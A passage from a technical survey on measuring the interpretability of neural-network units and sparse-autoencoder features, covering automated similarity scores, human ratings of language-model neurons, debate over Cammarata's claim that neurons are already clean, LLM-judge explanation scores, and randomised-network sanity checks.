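With the score, Zimmermann and colleagues could examine every unit in nearly all layers of 835 networks, more than 70 million units. Each network took less than an hour on average on a single graphics processor. They estimate that covering the same units with human participants would cost over a billion dollars. Even at $3.60 per unit, it would cost about $250 million.

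Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in most networks, so the differences between networks came mainly from their worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, scores formed two groups, one of them only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. Researchers who tested 84 units per network could easily miss such a low-scoring group or misjudge its size.

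More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study had found no such relationship when it used photographs, but it tested only nine networks, too few to detect a moderate one. Scores also tended to be higher in wider layers, which is consistent with the superposition hypothesis. However, width can correlate with other properties, such as a layer's depth, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not separate their effects.

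Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. Its average score was above chance before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 during the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined while the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors that help a little, such as one for blue, since blue in an image makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder for people to recognise. The images for units whose scores fell sharply fit this explanation, but nobody tested people on units from different stages of the network's training.

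Results for sparse autoencoders depended on the layer. In one layer of InceptionV1, where the units already averaged 0.91, dictionary elements scored about the same. In a ResNet50 layer where the units averaged 0.85, dictionary elements scored 0.92. A developer could use the score to find layers where a new basis is worth trying, and run human tests only on those.

### What the validation leaves open

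The human scores measure success in one task, and the machine score reproduces that task along with its flaws. Rearranging the calculation of d makes one of them visible:

d = (0.50 − 0.35) + (0.40 − 0.30)

The first bracket shows how much more the clock resembles the strongly activating references than the ladder does. The second shows only that the ladder looks more like the weakly activating ones. If the strong references were useless and the first bracket were zero, d would still be 0.10 and the probability 0.65. The program would choose correctly more often than chance without any information about what activates the unit. People can use the same shortcut, and in Colin and colleagues' test with uninformative photographs it helped them more with one network than with the other. A score that predicts human accuracy well should reproduce this bias, so we can't use it to determine which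 of two networks people understand better.

DreamSim compares images without forming any hypothesis about the unit, yet its scores predicted how well people would do on each unit nearly as accurately as the data allow. This high correlation fits Colin and colleagues' view that the task measures how alike a set of images looks. Participants may still have formed a correct idea of the unit, which similar pictures make easier, but a high machine score can't be evidence that they did.

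Like the human task, the score covers only a small part of a unit's behaviour. The 20 trials for each unit use its 200 most and 200 least activating photographs, so the other 99.97% of ImageNet's training set has no effect on the result. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the score with less extreme query images for their comparison of networks. That version is better suited to testing whether people could predict a unit's activation on ordinary photographs, but it needs a separate check against the human answers from the harder tasks.

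It is also unclear how far the validation carries over to other networks and images. Automatic coherence scores for topics had also agreed with human judgments in a test before they proved unreliable for neural topic models. All 835 networks had at least some training on ImageNet, and the human answers concern photographs of everyday things. In a medical network, DreamSim might score two tissue samples as almost identical when they look very different to a pathologist. DreamSim is also built from vision networks, so its score could be too high if the network under test relies on patterns that those networks detect but people can't see. Fine-tuning on human judgments should reduce this risk, but measuring by how much would require testing people on such a network.

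The approach can fail when extended to text. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) examined dictionary elements from a small language model. They used a program to represent each passage of text as a list of numbers, then measured whether passages that activate an element are closer to one another than to other passages. Across 56 elements, this score correlated at only 0.48 with how often people could find the one passage that did not activate the element. The figure is rough because the participants were the researchers themselves and their task differed slightly from the program's. One likely reason for the weak correlation is that an element may respond to a single word, while the program compares whole passages. Image-similarity measures have a similar problem when a unit responds to a small detail in an otherwise varied set of photographs.

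Automated scores can also disagree with one another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared several measures of sparse autoencoders trained on vision networks. Two of these measures, both designed to assess interpretability, were at most moderately correlated. A developer could therefore rank autoencoders differently depending on the measure, and would need human answers to decide which ranking to trust.

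The validation would be least likely to hold for networks trained to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues hope for a version of the score that training could optimise directly, but they warn that this might produce networks with excellent scores that people still can't understand. For example, training could make the images that activate each unit most strongly share an obvious colour, while the unit still responded moderately to a mixture of other things. The score would rise because it doesn't take moderate activations into account. Training could also move information that the network needs into combinations of units, which a unit-by-unit score would not measure. The choice of basis matters even without such training, since the relative ranking of ResNet50 and VGG16 reverses when people judge dictionary elements instead of units.

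Training did not reward units in the existing networks for having similar-looking top images, so such images were a reasonable sign that people would do well. Once training rewards that similarity, the old correlation of 0.80 is no longer a reliable guide to how well people will do. Developers would need to test people again on the optimised network, preferably with a task that the score does not imitate, such as predicting which part of a photograph matters.

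## Human ratings of language-model neurons and features

Similarity measures predict people's answers less well for text than for photographs, so much of the evidence about language models comes from people who read excerpts and judge what a unit responds to.

### Rating a unit from excerpts

The rater sees short excerpts with the tokens that activate the unit highlighted, and a list of the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next. The rater looks for one description that covers both, then judges how well it fits.

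One of Bricken and colleagues' dictionary elements activates most strongly on "the" in mathematical text and makes nouns such as "denominator" more likely. A rater might describe it as "'the' in mathematics", which fits so many of the excerpts that the rater could easily stop there. But the element also activates on words such as "special" and "this", so "predicts noun phrases in mathematical text" would be a better description. A low rating may mean that a unit has no theme or that the rater missed it. Bricken and colleagues say that some elements made no sense to them at first but became clear on closer inspection.

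They had hoped to find a measure of interpretability that didn't require human raters. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the activations, which is similar to description length. Its results did not generally match their own judgment of which elements were interpretable, and they concluded that they trusted no metric more than human judgment.

One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, therefore rated 162 neurons and dictionary elements without being told which were which. Jermyn first wrote down an interpretation and then scored it on a rubric that he and a colleague had designed:

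| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, does the size of the effect separate them from the ones that do? | 0 or 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks on the third question can't earn the extra point on the fourth. For "'the' in mathematics", a rater might give 3 for confidence, 4 for the strongly activating tokens, 3 for the likely next tokens and 3 for specificity, a total of 13. The marks for specificity discourage descriptions such as "English text", which would fit almost anything. However, 6 of the 14 points are for confidence and specificity, and a rater can be confident in a specific interpretation that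 is wrong. In a study of vision networks by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about the network whose elements they located least accurately.

Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 evenly spaced intervals and sampled excerpts from these, so that Jermyn saw weaker activations as well as the strongest. Jermyn scored 412 intervals, about 2.5 per unit, each in light of the unit's overall interpretation. They chose this design because many neurons seem to respond to one thing if you look only at their strongest activations, but to several things at weaker ones. Most of the experiments on image networks did not check for this.

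The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. The median interval for dictionary elements scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they called that threshold very subjective. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better.

The gap is too large to be an accident of sampling, and the blinding makes biased scoring less likely, although an expert might sometimes guess from the excerpts which kind of unit they came from. The absolute scores are less certain because a single rater can't show how much they would vary from person to person. Someone who did not recognise an HTTP request or computer code would presumably have scored many elements lower. Bricken and colleagues also left out 168 elements that were never active and 292 active on less than one token in a million. Almost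 none of the very rare ones are interpretable, but they make up only about 7% of the elements that are ever active, so including them would have lowered the median only slightly.

### Controls and checks with a correct answer

A dictionary might look readable only because language has patterns, even if the model has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new dictionary's elements responded to a single token, such as "nature", and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for the rest. They inferred that the model's training had created the richer elements in the original dictionary. They inspected the elements informally, so this is weaker evidence than the blind ratings.

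For a few elements, a calculation could replace the rater's opinion. One element seemed to respond to Arabic script, which a computer can recognise from the characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the element is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the element is barely active. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would reasonably conclude that the element responds only to Arabic script.

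Bricken and colleagues also found that switching the element off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and that holding it at a high value changed the text the model wrote. No single neuron matched the element. They found only one neuron with any Arabic script in its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. Leavitt and Morcos recommend tests like these because an interpretation can fail them. But the method works only for concepts that a program can detect. Bricken and colleagues chose these elements partly for that reason, and note that it would be hard to write such a program for, say, text about fantasy games.

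### The same neuron on different texts

Sampling the whole range of activations does not help if the texts are too narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found that the sentences that most activated a neuron could share a simple theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. The same was true of directions that combined several neurons.

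Suppose a neuron responds to a name followed by two numbers. In a dataset of sports reports, the sentences that activate it most would all give match scores, and in a dataset of sermons, they would all cite Bible verses. Two raters, each with one dataset, could write confident, specific descriptions that fit every excerpt they had seen but contradict each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrow range of English sentences in any common dataset and partly to the geometry of BERT's representations. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

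A rating therefore describes a unit and a particular body of text, just as the scores in the image experiments described a unit and a particular set of pictures. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, a large and varied text collection, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### More raters and cheaper ratings

Ratings are more informative when the same people compare two methods on one model, since any general tendency to be generous or strict then affects both. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary and gated sparse autoencoders this way in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder penalizes the total strength of its elements, which makes it underestimate how strong they are. The gated version determines which elements are active separately from estimating their strength. In a double-blind study,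 raters found the elements of the two versions similarly interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found much the same for another design, the JumpReLU autoencoder.

This result is useful to developers because the more accurate reconstruction came with no obvious loss of readability. The methods may still differ, since a study of this kind can easily miss a small difference. The raters' interpretations may also have been wrong.

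Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) address that second problem in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Crowd workers judge whether a described concept is present in an input, and the researchers compare the answers with the unit's activations. Earlier studies mostly asked whether a description fitted the top examples. Oikarinen and colleagues test whether it fits across all inputs, which takes many more answers with randomly chosen inputs. If a unit is active on 10 of 1,000 inputs, a random sample of 20 will contain none of those 10 about 82% of the time.

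Their solution is importance sampling. Raters see the informative inputs more often than chance would dictate, and each answer then counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p is the probability of choosing input x at random and q is the probability with which the researchers actually choose it. If half the questions concern the 10 active inputs, each of those has q = 0.5/10 = 0.05 instead of p = 0.001, so an answer about it gets a weight of 0.02. An answer about one of the other 990 gets a weight of 1.98. The estimate still describes the whole dataset, but it needs far fewer answers. Oikarinen and colleagues report that this reduced costs more than tenfold.

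They also combine several workers' answers with a Bayesian method. If a concept is present in 5% of inputs and workers are right 90% of the time, a single "yes" means there is only a 32% probability that the concept is present, because workers also wrongly answer "yes" for 10% of the inputs without it. Two independent "yes" answers raise the probability to 81%, and three raise it to 97%. Treating single answers as correct would therefore count many worker errors as faults in the descriptions.

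Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method on vision networks. It should be at least as useful for text, where each answer takes longer to give. However, it evaluates an existing description, so a poor result could mean either that the unit is hard to interpret or that the description is bad.

### The claim that neurons are already clean

The 2023 ratings helped persuade many researchers to study dictionary elements instead of neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. He had helped make the case for superposition, but now believes that the evidence for it was misread and that most neurons are legible with better tools. He describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

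Based on preliminary audits of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the models that Bricken and colleagues studied, negative values become zero, so each neuron has only one. In Qwen models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the network computes from its input:

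a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The first factor is a gate that is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. If g = 4, the gate is 3.93, and the activation is 7.9 when u = 2 and −7.9 when u = −2. One neuron can thus be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. When the poles are counted separately, a neuron with two unrelated roles, one at each pole, counts as two successes. If the poles were independent, a rate of 90% per pole would mean that each pole has one main role in 81% of neurons.

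It is tempting to read the change from a median score of 0 to 90% as progress in reading neurons, but almost everything about the two measurements differs:

| | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One layer with 512 neurons | Qwen3-32B, a full-sized language model |
| Thing judged | An interval of a neuron's activations | One pole of a neuron |
| Interpreter | One author, blinded | Cammarata's team, with automated tools |
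| Weak activations | Sampled evenly with strong ones | Included to a degree that depends on the threshold |
| Success | High marks for confidence, fit and specificity | One main job |

Large models may well have more readable neurons than a single-layer model, which has to do everything in one step. Better tools may find themes that a rater would miss. A more lenient criterion would also raise the figure. Separating these explanations requires applying the same procedure to both models. The same caution applies to OpenAI's automated scores from 2023. According to Cammarata, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable on the most generous measure of those scores.

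Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Depending on those choices, it responds to one thing or three. The essay gives a percentage because early readers felt lost without one.

Errors can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron occurred where the next word was "boat". The tool used only the text before each token, so it could not detect the connection. When Cammarata looked more closely at the strong activations of some sets of neurons, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

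Dictionary elements raise the same counting problem. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found one element for it in a dictionary of 512 elements, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a larger one. The network was the same each time, so the number of things it represents seems to depend partly on how finely one divides them.

Cammarata thinks it matters more why several things share a neuron, and proposes that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", as a branch sprouts smaller branches. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

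A short chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so if raters may invent the intermediate steps after seeing what a neuron responds to, no neuron could ever count as an arbitrary mixture. A better test is to watch the neuron during training and check whether the steps appear in the proposed order. It would be even better to predict what the neuron will start responding to next.

### The cat-and-car neuron

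The most famous polysemantic unit is in InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, describes how Nick Cammarata's team re-examined it.

The team suspected that the feature visualizations could mislead researchers. A program that maximises a unit's activation may add whiskers or fur because the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs, and a researcher who sees whiskers will think of an animal. The team therefore constrained the program to raise the activation along the paths that real photographs take through the network. Geirhos and colleagues had found that synthetic images activate a unit through different paths, and the constraint addresses this fault. The team also looked for the images that suppress the unit most.

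They concluded that the unit detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The new description is shorter than "cat faces or car fronts" and covers more of the evidence, including the flames and the fireboat, which no one would have expected from the old one.

The V-shape description is also loose. V shapes are common, and a person who looks for a shared outline in a varied set of pictures will often find one. The butterfly unit shows that a description can fit the top images and fail elsewhere. An experimenter could compare the two readings by telling some participants that the unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, and others that it responds positively to V shapes and negatively to round ones. Both groups would then predict its activation on new pictures, such as slices of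 pizza, open collars, cats seen from behind and cars seen from the side with their wheels visible. If the V-shape group did better on these and no worse on ordinary cats and cars, that would justify its description.

Images that suppress the unit also need careful interpretation. Round shapes help show what the unit computes, but InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero before passing them on. Later layers therefore receive zero from the unit both for a ball that strongly suppresses it and for a scene that barely does.

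If the V-shape reading is right, it bears on the argument that interpretability is relative to people. The unit counted as polysemantic until somebody noticed the shape, although its weights had not changed. A realist would say that it always detected V shapes and that researchers were mistaken. On either view, the claim that nobody could interpret the unit was partly about the people and tools of the time.

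Cammarata reinterprets a second classic example, in which InceptionV1 seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. 雷峰网 reports that the team now thinks these neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. The superposition account required a later neuron to recover the car information from that combination of neurons, but Cammarata adds in the essay that none does.

The team also tried to force superposition by shrinking one early layer from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few units, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. According to 雷峰网, all ten were interpretable but responded to broader categories, and one covered curves and rings that ten separate curve detectors had handled before. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. But it concerns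 simple shapes, which are easy to merge into broader categories. It might be harder to find a sensible category that covers both Korean text and academic citations.

Cammarata's essay reports that modern architectural improvements make 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons in vision networks easy to interpret, and 雷峰网 gives ConvNeXt as an example of such a design. But when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested people, ConvNeXt scored no better than InceptionV1. Both results could be correct, because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel sampled units from all layers, whereas Cammarata concentrates on the last layer and uses better visualizations. Showing that non-specialists can easily interpret these neurons would require testing people on the last layer with those visualizations.

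### Describing what neurons do

A month later, Goodfire published measurements for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They take this as a reason to concentrate on strong activations, where Bricken and colleagues also found the best fit. However, the average loss can hide larger effects on rare inputs, and those may be the ones that matter for safety.

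Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations into modes, according to which other neurons drive it and what effects it has. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a single concept. In the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode, a reader could call the two related, since Colorado has tornadoes and the words end alike, or could call the pairing a coincidence. Tigges and colleagues reduce this problem by defining a mode by its role in the computation and treating similarity of meaning as secondary. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

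Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. With the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. It could also simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. It could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

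The last two results are more impressive. Random text is an easy comparison, because a passage about Colorado differs from a random passage in many ways. Passages about Utah would be a harder test of the description. The judge is a language model, so these results show that an AI system can use the descriptions, whereas Jermyn's ratings concerned what a person could see in the excerpts. The descriptions are in ordinary language, so it would be simple to give them to people and compare the results.

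Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

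They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for reading a model's computation one step at a time, but the standard differs from the one used in 2023. Under that earlier standard, a rater who saw only the two passages, and not the word "John", would have had good reason to give up. Some consistency is also built into a neuron's output, because a neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation.

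### Objections

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier (*MIT Technology Review*, summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Potts said this in October, and the two studies from November partly answer his complaint that the essay was a hunch. His complaint about the underlying problems still stands, because a list of accurate descriptions doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

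*Media Monitor* also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata's figure counts neurons whose main function somebody can name, while Hilton's is a rough estimate of how much of the whole computation anyone can explain, so the two don't conflict. In Lipton's terms, Cammarata's figure is about decomposability, and Hilton's complaint is closer to simulatability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

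*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), shows how much work remains. It counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

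Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token, at one minute each, would take a person more than two years of full-time work. Many of the same neurons would come up again for the next token, so that one would take less time. But if 2% to 4% of the neurons were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, about 5,700 to 11,400 would still be unexplained, and nobody could tell whether they matter without knowing what they do.

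inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when one includes the neurons that are active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. By Goodfire's rule, it then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens between experts. A neuron that receives only tokens of one kind will seem to specialise in them. These results concern sparsity, so they don't test whether 90% of poles have one main job. For that, inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study.

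testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but returns to the reasons for wanting interpretability in the first place, among them to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that developers did not foresee. Such situations are, almost by definition, poorly represented in the text from which anyone writes a neuron's description. This is the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, and their remedy would suit the new descriptions too. Researchers could write them from one collection of text and have people use them to predict activations on a very different one.

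## Language models as judges of feature explanations

Tigges and colleagues had a language model check their descriptions of neurons because a large model has too many neurons for people to check. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then predict each neuron's activations from the description. The resulting explanation score measures whether a language model can use the description. It doesn't measure whether a person could use it, and a good score may not show that the network has learned anything.

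### From activations to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to dictionary elements in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on 10 million tokens of text and record where each element is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate the element, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
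3. Give the description to a language model acting as judge, along with new passages, and have it predict where the element is active.

The judge's task varies. In the original version, Bills and colleagues' simulation scoring, the judge predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of an element that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activation is 8 on "stop" in "we don't stop here" and zero throughout "the bus stop was". If the description is "the word 'stop'", the judge will predict 8 in both places, and the correlation over the eight words is 0.65. If the test included only the first passage, the correlation would be 1. Paulo and colleagues object that simulation scoring has focused on passages that activate the element,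 which hides this kind of error.

They therefore proposed detection, in which the judge says whether each passage activates the element at all. One way to score the answers is

score = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

Suppose the test has ten activating passages, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten others. A judge that follows the description exactly would get these scores:

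| Description | Other passages | Activating passages accepted | Other passages rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Chosen at random, none with "stop" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| "stop" | Five contain "stop" | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" | Either kind | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |

With random passages, the overly broad description gets a perfect score, as the correct one would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Collecting more random passages hardly helps, because few of them contain "stop". The test needs passages for which the descriptions give different predictions, such as those about bus stops. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating passages needs refinement.

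In fuzzing, their other main task, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description. A description that names the right word but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. They estimate that judging 100,000 elements with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 by simulation.

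A low score can have several causes. In an announcement with the same title as Bills and colleagues' paper, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly but that people wrote better ones, so the low scores were partly due to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues later found that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones. They also found that descriptions based only on the example passages with the strongest activations were more specific but missed many weaker activations, while descriptions based on passages from the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful.

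A description may also cover what activates a unit but miss what the unit does. OpenAI notes that a neuron active on full stops could be counting sentences or signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, and the method can't distinguish the two. Paulo and colleagues found an element with a detection score of only 0.6 whose effect was easy to describe, since activating it made the model produce words related to reputation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons as predictions of activation and as causal claims. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and there was little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

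### How well the judges agree with people

Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation between these ratings and each method's scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two methods that take less compute, one of which only measures how similar a description is to each passage, had correlations of 0.32 and 0.34. With 81 descriptions, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. The raters judged how well a description fitted text they could see, which is easier than using it to predict activations.

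Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *C2R*, a paper on training sparse autoencoders to avoid splitting one concept among several elements. Three annotators acted as both explainer and judge for 30 dictionary elements. For each element, they read passages that activated it, wrote their own description, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. On average, 97.3% of each annotator's 450 predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, the automated judge. The correlation between the annotators' scores for the elements and the automated scores was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

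The match rate can be high because most of the individual predictions are easy, whereas the correlation depends on whether people and the model do badly on the same elements. Suppose a person and the model both predict perfectly on 24 of the 30 elements. On three others, the person makes two mistakes each and the model makes none, and on the last three, the model makes two mistakes each and the person makes none. They then disagree on 12 of 450 predictions, so the match rate is 97.3%, the same as the reported average. But the correlation between their scores is −0.11, because each does badly only where the other does well. The actual correlation of 0.74 therefore shows that the difficult elements were largely the same for both.

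In one trial, the description was "words describing round or circular shapes", and judges could disagree about one of the 15 passages, which mentioned "the eleventh round" of a competition. A judge who follows the description would reject the passage, but one who suspects that the element responds to the word "round" might accept it. Each such decision changes the element's score by 1/15, or about 0.07.

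One annotator's correlation of 0.74 across 30 elements has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.87. This level of agreement is enough to separate clear successes from clear failures, but not to justify fine comparisons. Four of the five autoencoder designs that Jin and colleagues compared had average scores between 0.912 and 0.924. The study supports using GPT-5-mini to find badly described elements, but it can't show that people would rank these four designs in the order of their scores.

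Jin and colleagues' annotators also used their own descriptions, so the study doesn't test whether people can use the ones the explainer wrote. An explainer might write a description that another language model interprets correctly but that a person finds too vague to use. Giving people the explainer's descriptions without the example passages would test this. The annotators had high-school-level English, so they might also have found some passages harder than a fluent reader would.

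### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Even if the judge agreed with people perfectly, a high score could have little to do with what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 dictionary elements from each autoencoder and judge the descriptions by fuzzing.

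For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random representation at the input. This lowered the scores nearly to chance, so the judge wasn't simply accepting everything.

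The control suggests why random networks do well. A random network usually keeps different words distinct, and an autoencoder can recover them. Suppose the input to a layer is **x** = D**z**, where **z** lists which properties are present, mostly zeros, and D gives each property its direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives

W**x** = (WD)**z**

The directions have changed, but **z** is the same, so the output still combines a few properties at a time. Real networks also apply operations other than simple multiplication, but Heap and colleagues found in small examples that these can preserve or even strengthen the structure.

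Elements from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few words. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of an element's activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the element's total activation that falls on token i. An element that responds only to "nature" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different words has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random ones it stayed low. Fuzzing scores missed this difference because "the word 'nature'" is an accurate and easily used description. The judge made no mistake in accepting it.

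In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead. They kept a trained language model, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and froze or constrained part of each autoencoder. One version had random directions for its dictionary elements, another had random patterns of activation, and a third could change its directions only if they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders reached an explanation score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also came close on other common tests, including one that edits the model's knowledge.

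Calling the third version "random" is slightly misleading, because the autoencoder can still learn a good deal within the limit. A direction can combine 0.8 of its starting point with 0.6 of a useful direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), giving it a similarity of 0.6 to the useful direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space would usually have a similarity close to zero. Despite this caveat, the results make it hard to treat a score of 0.90 as evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

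Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions appearing much more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions they found were mostly the common ones. Researchers studying a real model have no list of the correct directions, so they could measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs the data but not how many of the directions it recovers.

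### The dead salmon test

The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for false positives.

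The paper proposes a direct remedy for similar mistakes in interpretability. Apply the whole method to many randomised copies of the network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, so the score is weak evidence that training made a difference.

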